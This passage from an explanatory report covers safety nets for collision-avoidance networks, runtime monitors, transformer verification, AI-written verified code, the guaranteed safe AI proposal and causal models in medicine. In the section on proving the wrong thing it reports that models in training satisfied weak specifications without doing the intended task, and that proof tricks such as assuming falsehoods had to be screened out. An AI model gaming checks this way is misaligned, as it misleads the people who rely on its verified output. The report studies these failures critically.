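### Correcting a network with a table

In some applications, a trusted answer already exists for every input and the network is only there to save memory. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table is one example. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, published a study of "safety nets" for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. They built each safety net as follows:

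1. Divide every input range into fixed values. For HCAS, 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings give 53,792 encounters for each of 40 networks. Each of the nine VCAS networks has about 4.05 million.
2. Train each network on all of its encounters. Memorising the training data is usually a fault, but here it is the aim, because the network will never receive any other input.
3. Run the finished network on every encounter and compare its advisory with the trusted table.
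4. Wherever they disagree, store the correct advisory in a correction table.

In flight, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the correction table. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise it runs the network. The result matches the trusted table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network requires a larger correction table.

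| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points across all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The correction table overrides the network at about one grid point in 290 for HCAS and one in 45 for VCAS. Computing an answer took less than 50 microseconds on average on a workstation processor, and the system needs only one answer per second.

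Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that the full table would need, but that table covers many more situations. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The storage saving that justifies the method has yet to be shown at full scale, where a single ACAS Xu network might have to cover 1.2 billion grid points.

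The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, while the safety net rounds to one of them, so the two can give different advice between grid points. An earlier version from 2021 proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a small part of the system. Matching the table does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, though rounding may make that easier to prove, because Bak and Tran's backward search works on rounded inputs.

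Safety nets cannot work for a camera, because there is no trusted table to correct the network against.

### When the monitor cannot see the danger

A monitor can act only on what the sensors report. If the camera misses a stopped car and the monitor uses the same camera, it will calculate a safe distance to the wrong vehicle. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore build on a design that checks a car's learned vision system with a conventional obstacle detector based on lidar. Its designers proved that the detector finds any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy:

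y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The detector is certain to find low obstacles only at short range, so the proof also limits how fast the car may drive.

Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use lane positions from the learned system, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. This condition stops an error in one from passing directly to the other, but both could still use the same sensor, so a dirty lens could affect both.

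The earlier lidar design had only one backup action, a full stop, which can slow traffic even when nothing is wrong with the learned system. Bansal and colleagues' version first sends the violated safety condition back to the learned planner so that it can propose another action. The car stops only if the new action also fails the check.

A car can at least stop, although stopping on a motorway is hardly safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, so a level turn works as a backup for the F-16 only while it has fuel, airspeed and clear airspace. Close to the runway, an aircraft may have to abandon the landing and climb away, and a failed engine could make that impossible too.

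### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A distance or an altitude is easy to check, but a monitor for a vision network has to judge whether the network has interpreted the image correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three simple monitors on a runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operational design domain. The second checks the image for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The third compares values inside the network with those from correct detections.

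The test set had 2,212 simulated images, and by a strict standard of accuracy the detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. The percentages below follow from the study's results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

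These are poor results. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, only slightly fewer than the three monitors caught. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance. The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the domain even when the detector is right.

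The unusual-image monitor did better on some deliberately damaged images than on others. With mild random noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the detector got right. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

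Some published figures look much better because the test is easier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke a runway network's internal activity into 512 recurring features and built a monitor that looks for 34 of them. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor ranks them correctly about 96% of the time. But the researchers made the images without a runway by cropping the runway out. The more dangerous case is an image in which the runway is visible but the network puts its corners in the wrong place. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

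Another approach is to check whether the corners the network finds fit the known shape of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tested such a check on artificial errors, in which some points lay 184 metres in front of their true positions. Such a check can detect points whose positions are inconsistent with each other, but not an error that moves them all consistently.

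### Insulin pumps and referral to a clinician

An automated insulin pump is the closest medical equivalent of a vehicle with a safety filter. It reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and can enforce a maximum. Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, one unit of earlier insulin is still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. To keep the patient above 70 mg/dL, a simple filter that ignores food would limit the next dose to:

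(180 − 50 − 70) / 50 = 1.2 units

This resembles the safe following distance, with active insulin in place of the car's speed, but the model is much less certain. After exercise, the same patient's glucose might fall by 70 mg/dL per unit. The 2.2 units would then lower it to 26 mg/dL, which is life-threatening, even though the filter worked as designed.

The pump also cannot always keep the patient safe by stopping. Suspending delivery does not remove insulin already in the body, and a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without insulin can become dangerously ill. If the glucose sensor is faulty, the dosing algorithm and the filter can both act on the same wrong reading.

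For a diagnostic network, the usual backup is to refer the case to a clinician. ASTM also allows a person to be an aircraft's backup. A clinician can handle cases that no simple program could, but nobody can prove that the clinician will be right or will have time to look. Referral also depends on the monitor detecting a problem. If a monitor for medical scans had the same rates as the three runway monitors combined, then in every 1,000 scans it would refer 408 and miss 105 of the network's 202 errors.

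## Formal guarantees for large general-purpose models

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and a vision-language model does so from both text and images. Developers are integrating such models into driving, healthcare and aviation (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*). The models are far larger than the networks in the proofs described so far, and they accept almost any input. Attempts to prove properties of them directly have had limited success. It has worked much better to have a model write a program together with a proof that the program is correct, so that engineers rely on the proof instead of the model.

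### Why transformers are hard to verify

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads determine how much each token should draw on the others. A head computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query q and a key k, both of length d. It then scores how relevant token j is to token i:

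score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all tokens m

A ReLU network multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the query and key vectors both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that bounds the two factors separately gets −1 to 1. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has up to a million attention scores per head, and each one is a sum of such products.

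Softmax causes a similar problem. Suppose a verifier has shown that token A's weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, B's is between 0.2 and 0.5, and C's is between 0.1 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow A and B to tie at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, so a tie would leave 0 for C, whose weight is at least 0.1. A therefore always has the largest weight, but a verifier can prove this only if it accounts for the sum.

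Transformers also divide the numbers in each layer by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) reported that modifying this step gave significantly tighter bounds with similar accuracy.

A verifier can preserve the relationships between these quantities by describing them with polynomials. But multiplying two polynomials of 100 terms each can produce 10,000 terms, and the next layer requires further multiplication. Dropping terms saves memory but loosens the bounds, so each extra layer either requires more computation or reduces precision.

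### What researchers have shown about GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this growth by approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function plus an error term. They applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Among other properties, they checked whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when every number in the embeddings changes by up to ε.

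| Model and layer | Parameters | ε | Cases certified | Cases with no counterexample found | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 124 million | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 124 million | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 355 million | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

They also checked whether the full GPT-2 small model would still predict the same next token. That token stayed ahead of the other 19 most likely candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 for 20 of the 50.

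Only the first-layer results are strict proofs. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated the error term from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence that the factor was large enough. However, a rare larger error could still invalidate a result.

The perturbations are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues' calibration puts ε values between 0.001 and 0.002 at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Users can only enter whole tokens, so the perturbation set contains no other prompt that a person could type. They got closer to real use with BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, by defining a set that encloses five paraphrases of a sentence. One of the two heads they examined kept its main token in only 43% to 57% of cases.

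*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competitions. Working one layer at a time, CORA computes a set that contains every possible output of that layer. This method is sound but incomplete, so it can leave a property undecided.

Even a complete proof that a model's next token stays the same across a set of inputs would fall far short of a safety guarantee. A hospital wants to know whether the model's advice could hurt a patient, and the model may give the same dangerous advice for every input in the set.

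### Bounding the chance of a harmful answer

Language models usually sample each token from probabilities they compute, so one prompt can produce many answers. Nazeri and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that the answer to a given prompt is harmful. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and use a separate classifier or a human moderator to decide which partial answers are harmful.

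Suppose the model chooses one token with probability 0.02 and then another with probability 0.1, and the two together are already harmful. Every continuation also counts as harmful, so the probability of harm is at least 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. If the search finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.0005, the lower bound rises to 0.0025. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search using patterns in the model's internal values that are associated with harmful answers. These patterns may be unreliable, but missing a harmful branch only makes the bound lower, not invalid.

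This can prove that a model is too dangerous, but a safety case needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, which Nazeri and colleagues estimate by sampling. If none of 1,000 sampled answers is harmful, the upper end of their 99% confidence interval is about 0.53%. This bound applies to only one prompt, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. The bound also depends on the classifier, which can miss harmful advice.

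When a language model controls a machine, engineers can instead get a guarantee from runtime assurance, which uses a monitor and a backup controller. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a robot. Somebody still has to write and verify both components, and language models have become very good at that.

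### How a model writes code with a proof

Formal verification of ordinary software is decades old but laborious. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code, and that large projects can take experts years. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both the code and the proof from a formal specification.

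Consider a function that limits the dose from an insulin pump. Its specification might be:

- if the requested dose is at most the limit, the result equals the requested dose
- otherwise, the result equals the limit

The model writes a program that compares the two numbers and returns the smaller. It also writes a proof with one case for each line of the specification. A checker examines every step and either accepts the proof or returns error messages, which the model uses to try again. As with the proof certificates for neural networks, engineers need to trust only the checker.

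Programs with loops are harder. One problem in VeriContest, a 2026 collection of competition problems in the programming language Rust, is to reverse the digits of a whole number. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of the input to the end of the result:

| Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The proof needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that moving the remaining digits across from the current position gives the correct final answer. It is true at the start and each pass preserves it, so the result must be correct when no digits are left. The same reasoning applies to a barrier function, which stays at or below zero at every step.

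In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints such as invariants, and an SMT solver fills in the rest of the proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks a complete proof. All three languages let programmers leave gaps in a proof while they are working on it. For example, a programmer can tell Dafny to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. Bursuc and colleagues had to search for such tricks and reject solutions that used them.

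### Progress since the 2025 benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on a large part of them. The models usually had five attempts per task and received the checker's errors after each attempt.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
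| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

These figures are now badly out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 VeriContest problems. Their tool, Rust-Prover, translates each program and its specification into Lean. The translation produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. For the digit-reversal problem, the model found the invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes.

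When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best proof score, at 13.95%. The increase to 100% overstates the models' progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem and wrote its proofs in Verus, while Opus 5.5 wrote in Lean and could submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues ran a smaller test that allows a fairer comparison, because the conditions were the same for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, failed all 43 of its attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten theorems at every setting except the lowest, where it proved eight.

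The proofs are about the Lean translations, so they apply to the original Rust programs only if the translations are correct. Serbanuta and colleagues ran translated programs from 105 of the problems on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust originals. They checked 658 of the translated specifications against test suites and used an AI agent to review the others, some individually and some by sampling. These checks are strong evidence that the translations are correct, but they do not prove it.

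Other results are closer to the software in vehicles and aircraft:

- **SPARK.** This version of the Ada language is designed for high-integrity software. A contributor to an Ada forum reported in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* that a model running on a desktop computer had solved 25 of 26 small tasks.
- **Graphics processors.** In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), the better of two models wrote code for 30 calculations of the kind neural networks use and proved every program equivalent to its reference. It proved that 23 of them were also free of memory errors. Such proofs could help to close the implementation gap between a verified network and the program that runs it.

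These programs are short. Tan also built a benchmark from a real cryptographic library, where preliminary results in May 2026 were weak.

### Proving the wrong thing

If the insulin specification required only that the result never exceed the limit, a program that always returns zero would satisfy it, and the patient would get no insulin. Tan saw models exploit this kind of weakness. Training with a reward for each verified program raised the success rate from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from programs that met a weak specification without doing the intended task. After Tan removed the weak specifications and gave models several turns to respond to errors, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

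Human-written specifications are often wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit the 161 human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark. The agents found errors in 80 of them, and the benchmark's developers accepted every finding. Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable interpretation. In CLEVER's original evaluation, only one problem was solved from start to finish. The best agents in the audit solved 96.2% of the problems with sound specifications, so faulty specifications had become a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

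A specification can also omit something important. On the medium-difficulty tasks in *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced 52 verified programs, but only 6 passed the ordinary tests, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Some of these failures probably came from translating the programs into Python, a slow language. Still, a collision-avoidance advisory that arrives ten seconds late is useless even if provably correct, so a specification for an aircraft must include time limits.

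*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write the specifications themselves. Its 884 tasks include some from aerospace and medical devices. An agent receives a Python program and must translate it into Lean, decide which theorems describe its correct behaviour, and prove them. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced files that Lean accepted as well-formed on every task in the main evaluation. But when a language model judged whether their theorems matched those written by people, neither system averaged more than 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Miranda and colleagues concluded that stating the right theorem is at least as hard as proving it.

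That conclusion is plausible, but the score probably exaggerates the problem. The language model's judgements are only estimates, and a theorem can be useful without matching the reference. Sosso and colleagues' agents wrote specifications that appeared valid for up to 98.8% of the CLEVER problems, although this figure relies on the agents' own assessments. The main VeriBench scores also exclude the aerospace and medical tasks. The tests used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models now outperform.

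Vericoding is therefore most promising for components whose purpose engineers can state exactly, such as a safe-distance monitor or a dose limiter. It does not help much with a runway detector, which has no complete specification.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach from programs to the actions of AI systems in the physical world. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

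1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect glucose. The specification might limit the probability of dangerously low glucose. It could also compare the AI system's action with doing nothing:

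P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. The verifier would have to prove this before the pump delivered a dose. This resembles runtime assurance, but a powerful AI could help to write the world model and search for the proof, so supporters hope that it will work in much more complicated settings.

### What Safeguarded AI has done

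Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted to demonstrate the system in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA set aside £18 million to develop specialised machine-learning capabilities, but cancelled that part of the plan in late 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon provide many of the same capabilities. ARIA redirected the money to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, as its *Safeguarded AI* page explains. Dalrymple became an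 adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's second reason for the change, given in the programme thesis of May 2026, is that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann also argues that AI has made the threat of cyberattacks more urgent. This work has a precedent in aviation, where verified software components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks during tests on a helicopter that carries a crew.

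ARIA features one application on the programme page, the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and is now developing and testing products with companies. Medical-device controllers and aircraft dynamics remain on Ammann's list of possible applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and no longer prioritises its original aim of showing a gatekeeper at work in a safety-critical physical system.

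### Can anyone specify harm or model a street?

Doctors cannot define harm with a formula. Chemotherapy, for example, injures patients in order to treat them, and whether the benefit justifies the injury depends partly on what the patient wants. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a specification can cover a narrow domain, such as keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL. That works for a pump with a single function, but a general medical chatbot is not limited in this way. Proving that it never recommends more than a drug's maximum dose would not show that it recommends the right drug.

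A city street presents a similar problem for the world model, which might have to include children behind parked vans, cyclists and ice. Ammann's answer is to represent uncertainty explicitly, using probabilities where the evidence supports them and ranges where it does not. In the earlier insulin example, the filter allowed a patient at 180 mg/dL, with one unit still active, another 1.2 units because it assumed that each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. If the effect could be anywhere from 50 to 70, the limit must be safe at 70:

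(180 − 70 − 70) / 70 ≈ 0.57 units

The guarantee now holds after exercise, but on an ordinary day the patient gets less than half the dose the old filter would have allowed. And if a unit of insulin ever lowers glucose by 90 mg/dL, the patient's glucose still falls to about 39 mg/dL. Assuming a wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful, as with safe following distances. On a street, a range wide enough to include everything a pedestrian might do could keep a car from moving at all.

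Ammann also proposes monitors that compare observations with the world model and raise an alarm when the two differ. These would help with gradual changes, such as a road getting slippery, but would be less useful when the first sign of an error is a child already in front of the car.

AI systems could make much more detailed models practical to build, and the CLEVER audit suggests that they can also find mistakes that people miss. But if the same AI writes the world model, the specification and the proof, the checker can confirm only that the three are consistent. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits depend on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are, and wants people to focus their review on the specifications and assumptions. Such review is realistic for a glucose model with a few equations. A model of a city street might be too large for anyone to read, and reviewers would have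 to rely on other AI systems to find out what it contains.

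## Causal models for prediction and treatment decisions

A world model for an insulin pump has to predict how a patient's glucose would respond if the pump gave a certain dose. Hospital records do not show this directly, because doctors chose the recorded doses, often for reasons that also affected the outcome. Causal models separate the effect of the dose from the effect of those reasons.

### Structural causal models and interventions

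A structural causal model is a set of equations and a graph stating which variables determine which others. In the definition that Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) use in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, every variable V has an equation of this form:

V ← f(parents of V, U)

V's parents are its direct causes, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to V. U stands for unobserved influences. Changing a parent can change V, but not the other way around.

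Suppose a hospital treats some patients and not others. Let S be the severity of a patient's illness, T the treatment and Y whether the patient dies. Severity influences the doctor's choice of treatment, and severity and treatment both influence the risk of death:

T ← f(S, U₁), Y ← g(S, T, U₂)

Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. It creates a correlation between treatment and death in addition to any effect of the treatment.

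An intervention, written do(T = t), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for T with the fixed value t and leaves the other equations alone. (With further assumptions, the same equations can also answer what would have happened in one particular case, which investigators may need after a crash.)

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the general rule for calculating the result. In the hospital's records, the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and outcome is a product of three factors:

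P(s, t, y) = P(s) × P(t | s) × P(y | t, s)

The middle factor describes how doctors choose. An intervention overrides that choice, so the factor drops out. Adding up the remaining product over all levels of severity gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, s) P(s)

The death rate in the raw records is instead:

P(y | t) = Σ P(y | t, s) P(s | t)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The raw rate uses the severity mix among patients who got treatment t, while the adjustment formula uses the mix among all patients.

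### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose the hospital's records contain the following figures:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share treated | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Treatment halves the death rate in both groups. But 80% of the treated patients are severe, compared with 20% of the untreated ones, so the raw death rates are:

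treated: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
untreated: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

The adjustment formula gives both severity groups a weight of one half, whatever the treatment:

treating everyone: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%
treating no one: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

A purely predictive model whose only input is whether a patient was treated would correctly predict a slightly higher risk for treated patients. If the hospital stopped treating people because of this prediction, deaths would rise from 165 to 250 in every 1,000 patients. Treating everyone would reduce them to 125.

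Adding severity to the model solves the problem here, but only because severity is the sole confounder and the hospital recorded it.

A similar error nearly affected the care of patients with pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

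The prediction was accurate for patients who received intensive care. A hospital that acted on it would have sent asthma patients home and taken away the care that was protecting them. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could remove a bad rule they could read, but could not tell what similar patterns the network contained.

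The adjustment formula might not have helped either. It needs the death rate of asthma patients under ordinary care, and if every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records would contain no cases from which to estimate it. Adjustment works only if each kind of patient sometimes gets each treatment.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Confounding also produces shortcuts, like the bear detector's reliance on snow. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was much more common in some collections than in others. The images also contained clues to their origin, such as the metal markers technicians use to label left and right, which often differed between sites.

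*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a preprint by the same team, measured how well the hospital system alone predicted pneumonia. It used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On a combined test set from two hospital systems, a rule that ignored the images and used only each system's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. A network could therefore appear to detect pneumonia well after learning little more than to recognise the hospital system.

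The hospital is a common cause of the marker and the pneumonia rate, which it affects through its mix of patients. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) interprets shortcuts the same way.

Another well-known shortcut is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The drain is an effect of the diagnosis, so a model that relies on drains does best on patients whose doctors have already found the collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network whose AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. They ran a similar test on MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812.

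The smaller gap does not prove that newer models have overcome the problem. For patients without a collapsed lung, the drain labels came from another network. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of these patients' images and found that the labels had missed a drain in three. Such errors put patients with drains in the group without them, which can hide a difference between the groups.

A more direct test is to alter one thing in an image and see how the predictions change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to real X-rays that showed no disease. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. The researchers then ran four existing models on each X-ray before and after the edit.

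In all four models, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. For Ark+, the less affected of the two large general-purpose models, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models had apparently learned that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once, which is true but does not establish what is in a particular image.

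The edits were imperfectly controlled interventions. An enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 92% of the edited images, depending on the disease requested, so some of the increase in enlarged-heart scores was justified. Such unintended changes are a less plausible explanation for a change in the hernia score.

The National Academies committee pointed out that developers who can anticipate a false correlation can build training data that breaks it. Cooke and colleagues did this by training a new model on both real and edited images. It relied much less on unrelated diseases, and its AUC on outside data improved for five of the six diseases tested. However, every edited image had only one added disease. This replaced the original false correlation with a weaker one in the opposite direction, so the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

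### Causal confusion in learned driving

Developers can train a driving network to imitate a human driver, using recorded camera images and the driver's actions. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking almost always occur together in the recordings, so the network can predict braking from the light. A network that relies on the light will fail to brake when it drives the car itself, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

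*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that a network that learns from human drivers to brake when the brake light is on has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. The real cause is a hazard such as a pedestrian. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this kind of mistake as a fundamental problem of imitation learning. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder because it causes both the braking and the light.

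A car's own speed and recent actions can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard, so covering the dashboard would not solve the problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the system records ten decisions per second. In 299 of the 300 recorded decisions, the correct action is the same as the previous one. A network that repeats its last action would never drive off when the light turned green, but it would be right 99.7% of the time, so a test on recorded data would barely detect the fault.

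More data of the same kind does not help much, because the correlation is just as strong in a larger collection. A better remedy is to let the network drive while an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. The training data then include the situations that result from the network's own mistakes, but the expert's time is expensive, and a car that makes mistakes on a public road is dangerous. The 2019 paper proposed finding the true causes of the expert's actions, but tested its solution only in simplified settings.

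Causal confusion remains an unsolved problem in imitation learning, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still described it as a hazard in November 2026. Except when they could ask an expert, researchers have so far needed a separate fix for each form of it, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model that doesn't rely on shortcuts can also do harm, because doctors who act on its predictions change the outcomes it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients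 with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients more likely to benefit.

An invented example shows why the usual checks can miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The hospital used to give every patient radiotherapy.

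| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One patient in ten has died because of the new policy of withholding treatment. The model's AUC has still gone up, because the policy widened the survival gap between the groups and made survival easier to predict.

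A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a model identifies people with a 20% risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them a drug that cuts the risk to 10%. If everyone else has a risk of 5% and the groups are equal in size, the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

Another common check is whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. This would detect a change in the radiotherapy example, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive, but it would also flag the successful heart drug. Perfect calibration both before and after doctors start using a model is a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that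 is well calibrated at both times has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where the treatment makes no difference.

These results assume one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real policies are more complicated, but the mechanism does not depend on those simplifications. In simulations, the harmful pattern appeared with ordinary treatment effects. Doctors already use predictions in this way. For example, some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

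van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, which is what P(y | do(t)) describes. To find out whether a deployed model helps, they recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can use it and comparing their patients' outcomes.

### Do causal features transfer better?

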